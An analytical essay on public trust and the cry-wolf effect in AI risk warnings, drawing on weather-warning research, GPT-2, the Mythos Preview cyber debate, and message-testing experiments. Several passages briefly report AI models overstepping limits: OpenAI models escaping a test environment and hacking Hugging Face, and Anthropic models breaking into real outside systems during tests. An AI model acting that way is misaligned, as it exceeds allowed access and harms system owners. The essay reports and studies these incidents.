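Players who had seen many false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. This is good evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because the forecasts were randomly assigned. But the effect was small compared with that of the forecast itself, and players still paid more when the stated probability was higher. The players, who had only nine rounds to learn from, probably lost too little trust, since anyone who knew how the exaggerated forecasts worked would have discounted them heavily.

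Players who had experienced missed alarms paid more for protection afterwards, whether or not they received a warning. In a real dispute, though, a source that keeps quiet to protect its reputation could damage it if a disaster follows. Lim and colleagues describe a survey by Ripberger and others in which people who thought the National Weather Service missed tornadoes trusted it less, as did people who thought it gave false alarms.

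People who first receive inaccurate warnings may also trust later ones less, even when those are more accurate. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, participants who first received inaccurate forecasts later rated more accurate ones 2.4 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.9 among those who received the accurate ones first. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues note that this experiment did not separate false alarms from missed ones. It also covered at most a couple of hundred imaginary nights, so it cannot show how long the lower trust lasts.

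Weather forecasters behave as though the cry-wolf effect were real. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models flood warnings, calls the effect's existence "still debatable" but argues that without it, weather services could not justify their current warning thresholds and should issue warnings more often.

### Distrust that spreads to other sources

In all these studies, a source's own errors counted against it. Wind turbine syndrome raises the question of whether a failed claim also lowers trust in people who had nothing to do with it. The best evidence on this concerns whole fields and professions.

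During the 2010s, psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results. Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens (2018) told some of their 1,129 participants about these failures. Those participants trusted past psychological research less than a control group did, but did not trust future research significantly less. Tobias Wingen and colleagues (2020) also found that low replicability reduced trust in psychology. They then tried to restore trust, for example by explaining that researchers had become more transparent, but found no clear improvement.

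The participants had reason to generalise, because they had learned that the problem was common in psychology. The experiments are less informative about a claim like Pierpont's, which came from one doctor using poor methods. They also did not test whether people who had lost faith in psychology trusted chemists or engineers less.

A scandal over climate research suggests that scandals do the most damage to trust among people who already had reasons to dislike the message. In 2009 somebody published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating their findings. Several inquiries later cleared them. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) found that Americans' trust in climate scientists had fallen after the affair, mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. The economy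 and the news also changed between the surveys, so the emails may not explain the whole decline.

People can distrust a whole category of statements without rejecting particular true ones. Sacha Altay and colleagues (2024) showed Americans sets of news headlines in which the share of false headlines ranged from 17 to 83 per cent. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but they did not rate individual headlines as less accurate. Similarly, after a few discredited warnings about AI, people might tell a pollster that they distrust such warnings in general, yet believe the next specific one as readily as before.

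### Genetically modified food and trust in government

Officials can also lose trust by declining to act on a doubtful claim. In *How risk communication affects public trust in government* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), 369 Chinese university students read one of three texts about genetically modified food. One was neutral, one described technological risks, and one presented the food as part of a foreign plot against the Chinese people. On a four-point scale of worry, the conspiracy group averaged 2.44 and the neutral group 2.09. The conspiracy group also wanted much stricter policy, averaging 3.31 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.23 for the neutral group. The group that read about technological risks did not differ significantly from the neutral group on either measure.

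The researchers measured trust in government only among the 119 students who had read about the plot. Some then saw headlines about the government restricting genetically modified food, and others saw headlines about the government promoting it. Trust averaged 3.96 out of 6 in the first group and 3.64 in the second. The difference is statistically significant but small. The measure was also rather crude, since students rated how well four pictures matched the relationship between government and public.

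Li and colleagues conclude that conspiracy narratives erode trust in government. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they did not measure trust among students who had read the other texts. They also did not tell anyone that the plot was false, so the experiment does not show what happens when a claim is discredited. It does suggest that people who have just heard frightening claims about a technology may find a government that supports it less trustworthy. A government could gain trust by restricting something harmless, but that trust would not match how trustworthy the government is.

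### False alarms that were not false

The public often hears about false alarms from people who oppose regulation, and their examples may be wrong. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of 88 cases that critics had described as regulatory false alarms. They confirmed only four: the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a maize disease. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or still scientifically unsettled. In some, the authorities had never regulated at all.

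The swine flu campaign shows how much harm a real false alarm can do. More than 40 million Americans were vaccinated against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused a paralysing nerve disorder in some of them.

Hansen and Tickner started from a list of disputed cases, not from all warnings, and they counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed the action to be unnecessary. Their 4 in 88, or about 5 per cent, is therefore not the share of all warnings that are false. Wind turbine syndrome would probably not have qualified in Australia, because planning authorities there generally declined to act on it. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false. The review is better evidence that critics are too quick to declare warnings false than that false warnings are rare. If false alarms lower trust, warnings wrongly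 believed to be false could lower it too.

### Y2K and harms that somebody prevented

A warning that leads people to prevent harm can later look like a false alarm. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that this "Y2K bug" could disrupt banks, power stations and other services. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing their systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

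The Y2K bug was real. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, and repairs did not fix every fault. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

It is harder to judge how much of the spending was necessary. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and had no major disaster. This is the right kind of comparison, and it casts doubt on the most extreme predictions. But those countries relied less on computers in some services, used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and could fix minor faults as they appeared. The people who gave the warning could have been right about the fault and still have exaggerated its consequences.

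The people who warned about Y2K were in a fairly favourable position because they had a fixed date and could demonstrate the fault beforehand, whereas someone who prevents a war or an epidemic often has no fixed date and no way to demonstrate the danger in advance.

### How far this carries over to AI

Tornado warnings come from one agency, concern one kind of event and usually prove right or wrong within an hour. Warnings about AI come from companies, academics and campaigners, concern anything from lost jobs to human extinction, and often don't say when the harm will happen. The south-eastern counties averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and residents still could not estimate how many had been false. The public seems unlikely to keep a more accurate count of false warnings about AI. Trust is therefore less likely to fall slowly with each failed prediction than to depend on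 a general impression formed from a few memorable failures, or from what other people say about them.

People's existing trust probably affects how common they think false alarms are more for AI warnings than for weather warnings. In the telephone study, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, although the survey could not show which opinion came first. People can see whether a tornado has hit their street, but warnings about AI seldom resolve so clearly, so supporters and critics can disagree about whether the same prediction was a false alarm.

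Responding to a warning about AI could also be more burdensome than sheltering from a tornado, which takes a few minutes. Delaying a useful AI system could cost money or postpone a medical treatment, so people might resent a false alarm more. The hazards research that Trainor and colleagues review gives some reason to doubt this, since Dow and Cutter found little sign of a cry-wolf effect after hurricane evacuations, which are expensive and disruptive. But coastal residents can follow the next hurricane on a map and know from experience that hurricanes happen, while people have no such experience of a catastrophe caused by AI.

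The psychology experiments suggest that a failed AI prediction would damage trust in other AI researchers more readily than the collapse of wind turbine syndrome would. None of the experiments described here directly tested whether a discredited claim about turbines affects trust in AI researchers. To test this, researchers could tell one group that a health scare about turbines had been discredited, tell a second that an AI prediction had failed, give a third an unrelated article, and then show all three the same new warning about AI. They would need to measure both general distrust and disbelief in the particular claim, because one can occur without the other.

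Y2K also suggests that AI developers should keep dated records of their tests, the faults they find and the repairs they make. If they correct a dangerous fault before it harms anyone, the public will see only that nothing happened. The records would let outsiders distinguish a prevented harm from a false alarm. They would be equally useful to sceptics, because they would also show when a warning had led to years of testing that found no fault.

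## The record of warnings about AI

People who argue about whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf usually cite the same few warnings. The people who gave those warnings were not equally confident, and outsiders could check only some of the warnings.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. It published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses of such a model, including writing misleading news articles, impersonating others and automating spam.

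OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model and hoped mainly to give people more time to discuss what to do. It described the model's failures, such as writing about fires burning under water, and estimated that even on familiar subjects only about half of the model's samples were reasonable.

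Headlines were much more definite. A typical one was TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it had never meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It couldn't be sure the model was safe, and it was more worried about text generators in general. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for sending selected journalists an email that mixed news of one model with a general argument about publishing research, and blamed the press for running articles, many of them careful, under alarming headlines.

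OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. By then, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but nobody had found them doing so. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which OpenAI had already released. That small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

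The lack of misuse is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public had only had the smaller versions, but no notable disaster followed the full release either. OpenAI took a precaution, admitted it might be unnecessary, and dropped it after nine months. This was not a false alarm, because OpenAI had not predicted serious harm from GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the release, OpenAI hoped the delay would help the public get used to mistrusting what they read "a little more". But many people saw only the headlines, and to them GPT-2 was a harmless program that a laboratory had called too dangerous to release.

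### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability, date or specific policy proposal.

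Because the statement was so short, people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. They could agree with it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Its only evidence was the names of its signatories, many of whom were not independent of one another.

The names on the 2023 statement do show that people who build AI take the risk of extinction seriously. Before then, a newspaper reader could reasonably have supposed that they regarded it as science fiction. Wind turbine syndrome never had comparable expert support.

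Nothing that has happened since could confirm or refute the statement. Some people who agreed with it worried at the time that it had come too early. They thought that if AI brought mostly benefits and ordinary harms for several years, the public might remember 2023 as a panic, perhaps just as the real danger began. Others replied that AI would keep advancing so visibly that few people would think the warning silly. So far the second view has held up better, because AI has advanced very quickly and Americans have become more concerned about it. But three years is a short test, and growing concern does not show that the danger is real.

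### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. The investor Sarah Guo argued more broadly that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

Guo's historical argument is weak. Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which did kill people, but these were fears of local harm. A closer parallel is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists who examined the idea were confident that it would not. Experts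 have no similarly reassuring consensus about AI, because some of the most prominent are among those giving the warning. This rebuts the claim that fear of AI is just the usual panic about a new machine, though experts can be wrong.

Roose's charge is harder to assess because showing that somebody cried wolf requires a warning that failed, and critics seldom quote one. Defenders of the safety movement point out that neither the 2023 statement nor that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models gave a date. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his estimate can't be proved wrong before 2043. One defender asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false and judged that none of the replies qualified.

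The Twitter search was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most probably sympathised with the person asking. Failed predictions are also scarce because many of the warnings had no date and so could not fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects catastrophe.

Critics have better evidence in the movement's policy proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models whose training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, on the grounds that they might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models above that threshold, and these turned out to be nowhere near capable of posing such a risk. Defenders reply, correctly, that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, just as a law requiring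 smoke alarms does not predict a fire in every house. But the proposal did reflect a poor judgement about where the danger might begin.

A small campaign group, StopAI, reportedly went further and claimed that any model above a similar size risked causing sudden extinction. If so, that was a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Whether it should count against Hinton depends on how much his reasoning resembles StopAI's, which the public can't easily judge.

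Some defenders have accepted a deadline. The one who searched Twitter conceded that it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within about ten years. It would help if critics likewise named something short of a catastrophe that would change their minds.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning of April 2026 was much more specific than OpenAI's or the 2023 statement. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the company restricted access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

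Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Officials in several countries met with banks, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer, and that some thought the reaction overblown. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws.

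In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two skills that an attacker needs and that much of the debate had treated as one. The first is finding a vulnerability, a weakness in a program. The second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use a known weakness, for instance to crash the program or take control of it.

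Anthropic's claim about exploits held up. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics who thought the two models equal had used results from an earlier internal version of Mythos. Others had relied on tests so easy for both models that a difference would hardly show.

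The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing included up to 100 million dollars of credits for using the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE says that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although it is easier to recognise a known flaw than to find one in a large program.

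Curl, widely used software for transferring data, was a harder test for Mythos. Mythos reported five problems in it, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. But those tools had already been run on curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The result is weaker evidence of how Mythos would perform on neglected software, which is common.

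Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities are more than hype, and that making them widely available would force companies to repair flaws much faster. British government testers also found an advance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and that in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months:

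2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster estimate, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Sceptics also argue that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed. This is fair evidence against anyone who expected disaster within weeks, but weaker evidence against Anthropic, which had restricted the stronger model and given companies time to repair their software. As with Y2K, a quiet few months could mean the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked.

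Some of those who had spread the warning revised their confidence in it publicly. The careers charity 80,000 Hours published an explainer video within days of the announcement, and critics called it alarmist. Wiblin responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, putting himself at "50/50" on the question. By late June the argument mattered less. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities out of attackers' hands.

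### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Outsiders could at least run tests with Mythos, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public to accept a discovery that nobody outside the companies could examine. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that each had, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government adopted to withstand future quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

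The statement came at the end of a confusing week, partly because there were two sets of findings. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers, had checked it and found no practical danger. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that the attack would take more computation than attacks already known. Rumours had been circulating for days, and Knodel finds it ironic that people took the panel's appearance as a sign of catastrophe when it had been set up to give calm advice.

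Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, it and two other agencies said jointly that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports both statements. They are compatible, because replacing encryption across a large network takes years, and a spy can record messages now and decrypt them later. But they sounded contradictory to many people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged. One US official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food.

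Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely. This lack of detail led to widespread speculation online, including predictions that banks were days or weeks from disaster.

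The best outside support comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC employs people who can judge such a claim, and it has no AI model to sell. But it had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms. His confirmation is stronger evidence than the companies' word but much weaker than a published replication. Confirming the discovery also suited him, because he used it to insist that Britain's existing deadlines for changing encryption "aren't optional".

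Anthropic was more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system depended on. Anyone can check an attack like that by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. If the December findings amounted to a complete break, the companies could demonstrate it without publishing the method, by recovering a key that an outsider had generated. This would reveal which algorithm was at risk, which may be reason enough not to do it. If the findings only somewhat reduce the computation an attack needs, leaving it far beyond any existing computer, the companies would have nothing to demonstrate.

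### Are companies' warnings marketing?

People have suspected AI companies of exaggerating danger to advertise their products since at least GPT-2. In 2019, the researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had early access to OpenAI's results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found the field divided over whether withholding the large model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

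The motive has grown since. A program that is dangerous in the wrong hands must also be powerful, and companies and governments were pressing for access to Mythos soon after Anthropic restricted it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 and wanted to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast.

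A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give its warning less weight, because a warning the company would give even if it were false isn't evidence of danger. But the motive doesn't show that the warning is false. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse. Edison had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and he was wrong that alternating current had no place in people's homes, but the high-voltage wires over New York were in fact killing people.

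Unlike Edison, AI companies warn about their own products, which can cost them sales and invite regulation. This makes the marketing theory less convincing but doesn't rule it out, since the attention from a short restriction may be worth more than the lost revenue. Companies also have a motive to reassure, so anyone who discounts their warnings as self-interested has the same reason to discount their reassurances. It is convenient to be able to say "no immediate threat" before a share sale, and Johnson notes that the cryptography statement also argued against restricting American companies' research.

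Outside checks solve this problem by letting listeners rely on someone other than the company. Checks on Mythos restored most of the credibility of the claim about exploits, but much less of the credibility of the claim about finding flaws. The theory that such warnings are marketing predicts that independent testers would find little, which was wrong for exploits. The NCSC restored some credibility to the cryptography findings. OpenAI did not give partners access to the larger versions of GPT-2 until some months after the headlines, when the public had already made up its mind. Nobody can run an equivalent check on the 2023 statement, but the marketing theory explains it poorly because many of its signatories had no AI company to promote.

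### Grading the evidence

The phrase "AI is dangerous" covers claims supported by very different evidence. The table sorts some of these claims by kind of evidence and lists the nearest counterparts from the dispute over wind turbines.

| Kind of evidence | Warning about AI | Wind turbine syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Documented incident | Models have broken into real companies' systems | Families near turbines felt ill and moved out |
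| Controlled test | Models can carry out simulated cyberattacks | Sham-controlled trials of infrasound |
| Finding confirmed in secret | AI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | No counterpart |
| Forecast that time will test | AI-run cyberattacks will become more common | Objectors expected illness from turbines not yet built |
| Forecast of something without precedent | AI could cause human extinction | No counterpart |

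The incidents are the hardest to dispute. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These cases show that such break-ins can happen without anybody intending them, but not how often they will happen or how bad they could get.

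The families Pierpont interviewed were also real cases, but her interviews could not show that the sound caused their illness. Investigators of a computer break-in usually have step-by-step records of what the program did, so the cause is much less open to dispute. It is harder to establish why a model behaved as it did, and for that the public depends heavily on companies investigating themselves.

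Claims about infrasound and warnings about AI differ most sharply in their results under controlled testing. When researchers tested infrasound against a sham, the claim of harm failed. Mythos did better than earlier models at attacking simulated networks in government tests, as Anthropic had said it would. However, a simulated network may be easier to break into than one with a security team watching it.

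The December cryptography findings are hard to classify because the evidence may be excellent, but few people have seen it. The history of infrasound is a reason to be cautious about official confirmation. The German geoscience agency's mistake about turbines went uncorrected for years, even though the study was public and outsiders could check it. Only a small group can check the cryptography findings for mistakes.

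Some forecasts will soon be tested against events. In a letter published in August 2026 and reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, technology companies predicted that AI cyberattacks would become more numerous and more complicated in the following months. The objectors at Trawool also made a testable forecast when they said that the planned turbines would make them ill.

The forecast of extinction has the weakest direct evidence of any claim in the table, and the stronger evidence for the other claims supports it only in part. A model's ability to write exploits makes it more plausible that AI could do great damage to computer systems. The extinction forecast also depends on much more capable systems arriving, people failing to control them, and nobody recovering from that failure. Researchers can test some of these steps on present systems, but no experiment tests the whole argument. Wind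 turbine syndrome is in a worse position because its central claim failed a fair test.

Claims can move from one grade to another. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* observes that the International AI Safety Report, a regular review by experts, treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, while the 2026 edition described real ones, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. People who warned about such attacks before 2025 made a forecast that came true. That is a good reason to take their next warning about cyberattacks seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept what they say about extinction.

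## Experiments on messages about AI risk

The forecast of human extinction has weaker direct evidence than other warnings about AI, and some critics think repeating it is itself harmful. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk draws concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the Meta executive Nick Clegg have all made this argument. Researchers have since tested how people respond to warnings of catastrophe and which messages about AI move them most, but have rarely checked whether the messages leave people better informed.

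### The distraction hypothesis

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from articles and interviews. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk increases AI hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from dealing with present harms.

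Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to 25.2 billion dollars, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms, and that many academics and politicians signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. One of these researchers is not neutral, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. The reply is still a fair answer to critics who claim without evidence that talk of extinction increases investment, though it does not rule that effect out.

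These premises are about companies, investors and politicians. A simpler version of the hypothesis, which is much easier to test, is that ordinary readers might worry less about bias or lost jobs once they start worrying about extinction.

### Hoes and Gilardi's test

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people from the Prolific survey panel. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

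The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not vary by topic.

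Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

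If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with the control group. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
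|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in May, only just missed statistical significance, so it deserves to be taken seriously. It did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one. The published significance level implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the June result, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

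Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to take literally because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. As in the German survey of AI scenarios, people may have rated different harms on different scales.

### What the test leaves open

The experiments provide little evidence about the distraction that Swoboda and colleagues describe, because it takes place in institutions. A person can rate two dangers ten out of ten, but a parliament with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between them. Evidence of this distraction would have to come from records of what legislators debated and what funders paid for, before and after warnings of extinction became prominent. In the University of Zurich's account of the work, Hoes concludes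 cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

An experiment that shows people five headlines in one sitting also cannot measure how they would respond to repeated warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups now pay popular YouTubers to spread their message, and that an episode of the science programme SciShow sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.8 million views. Someone who sees such warnings every month for years might become more worried, lose interest, or grow suspicious of whoever is paying.

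Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including support for a petition, belief in conspiracies and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI. They did not ask how much participants trusted the source of the headlines. Their results are evidence against one worry about extinction warnings, but they cannot show whether such warnings make people trust later ones less.

### Messages chosen to mobilise people

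People who campaign on AI instead want to know what to say to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

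Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups of the public, though they came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, so three messages are evidently too few to represent a theme reliably.

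The method Trippenbach and colleagues used cannot support their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Participants had to mark one of the four messages as the least compelling even if they found all four alarming, so the scores rank the messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them worked. The researchers did not include a group that saw no message or check whether participants later signed a petition or wrote to a representative. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected them with political action, which casts some doubt on the highest-scoring theme.

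The paper says the extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with things outside their own experience. All three explanations are plausible, but the message test did not measure any of them. People might also find the extinction messages less compelling because they think extinction is unlikely.

The paper openly aims to mobilise the public. Its authors believe that the existential risk is real and hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for policies that also reduce AI's other risks. They recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", just after explaining that such stories lead people to overestimate how often the harm occurs. This may well be good advice for getting attention, but anyone who follows it should expect it to leave the public with a less accurate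 idea of how common the harm is.

Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 suggest that a documented event can be more persuasive than a warning from a famous person. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, divided by sex and politics, who heard a scripted case for regulating AI. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, participants instead heard how OpenAI's models had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed to them like scaremongering.

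The comparison is suggestive at best, because Engagious gives no figures and the August script differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Still, listeners can check an incident, whereas they cannot check an executive's opinion about the future. How much the incident should persuade them is less clear, since an unintended break-in is far less serious than a threat to everyone alive. Campaigners may not need to claim that the incident shows such a threat, because participants in the July groups supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

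### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

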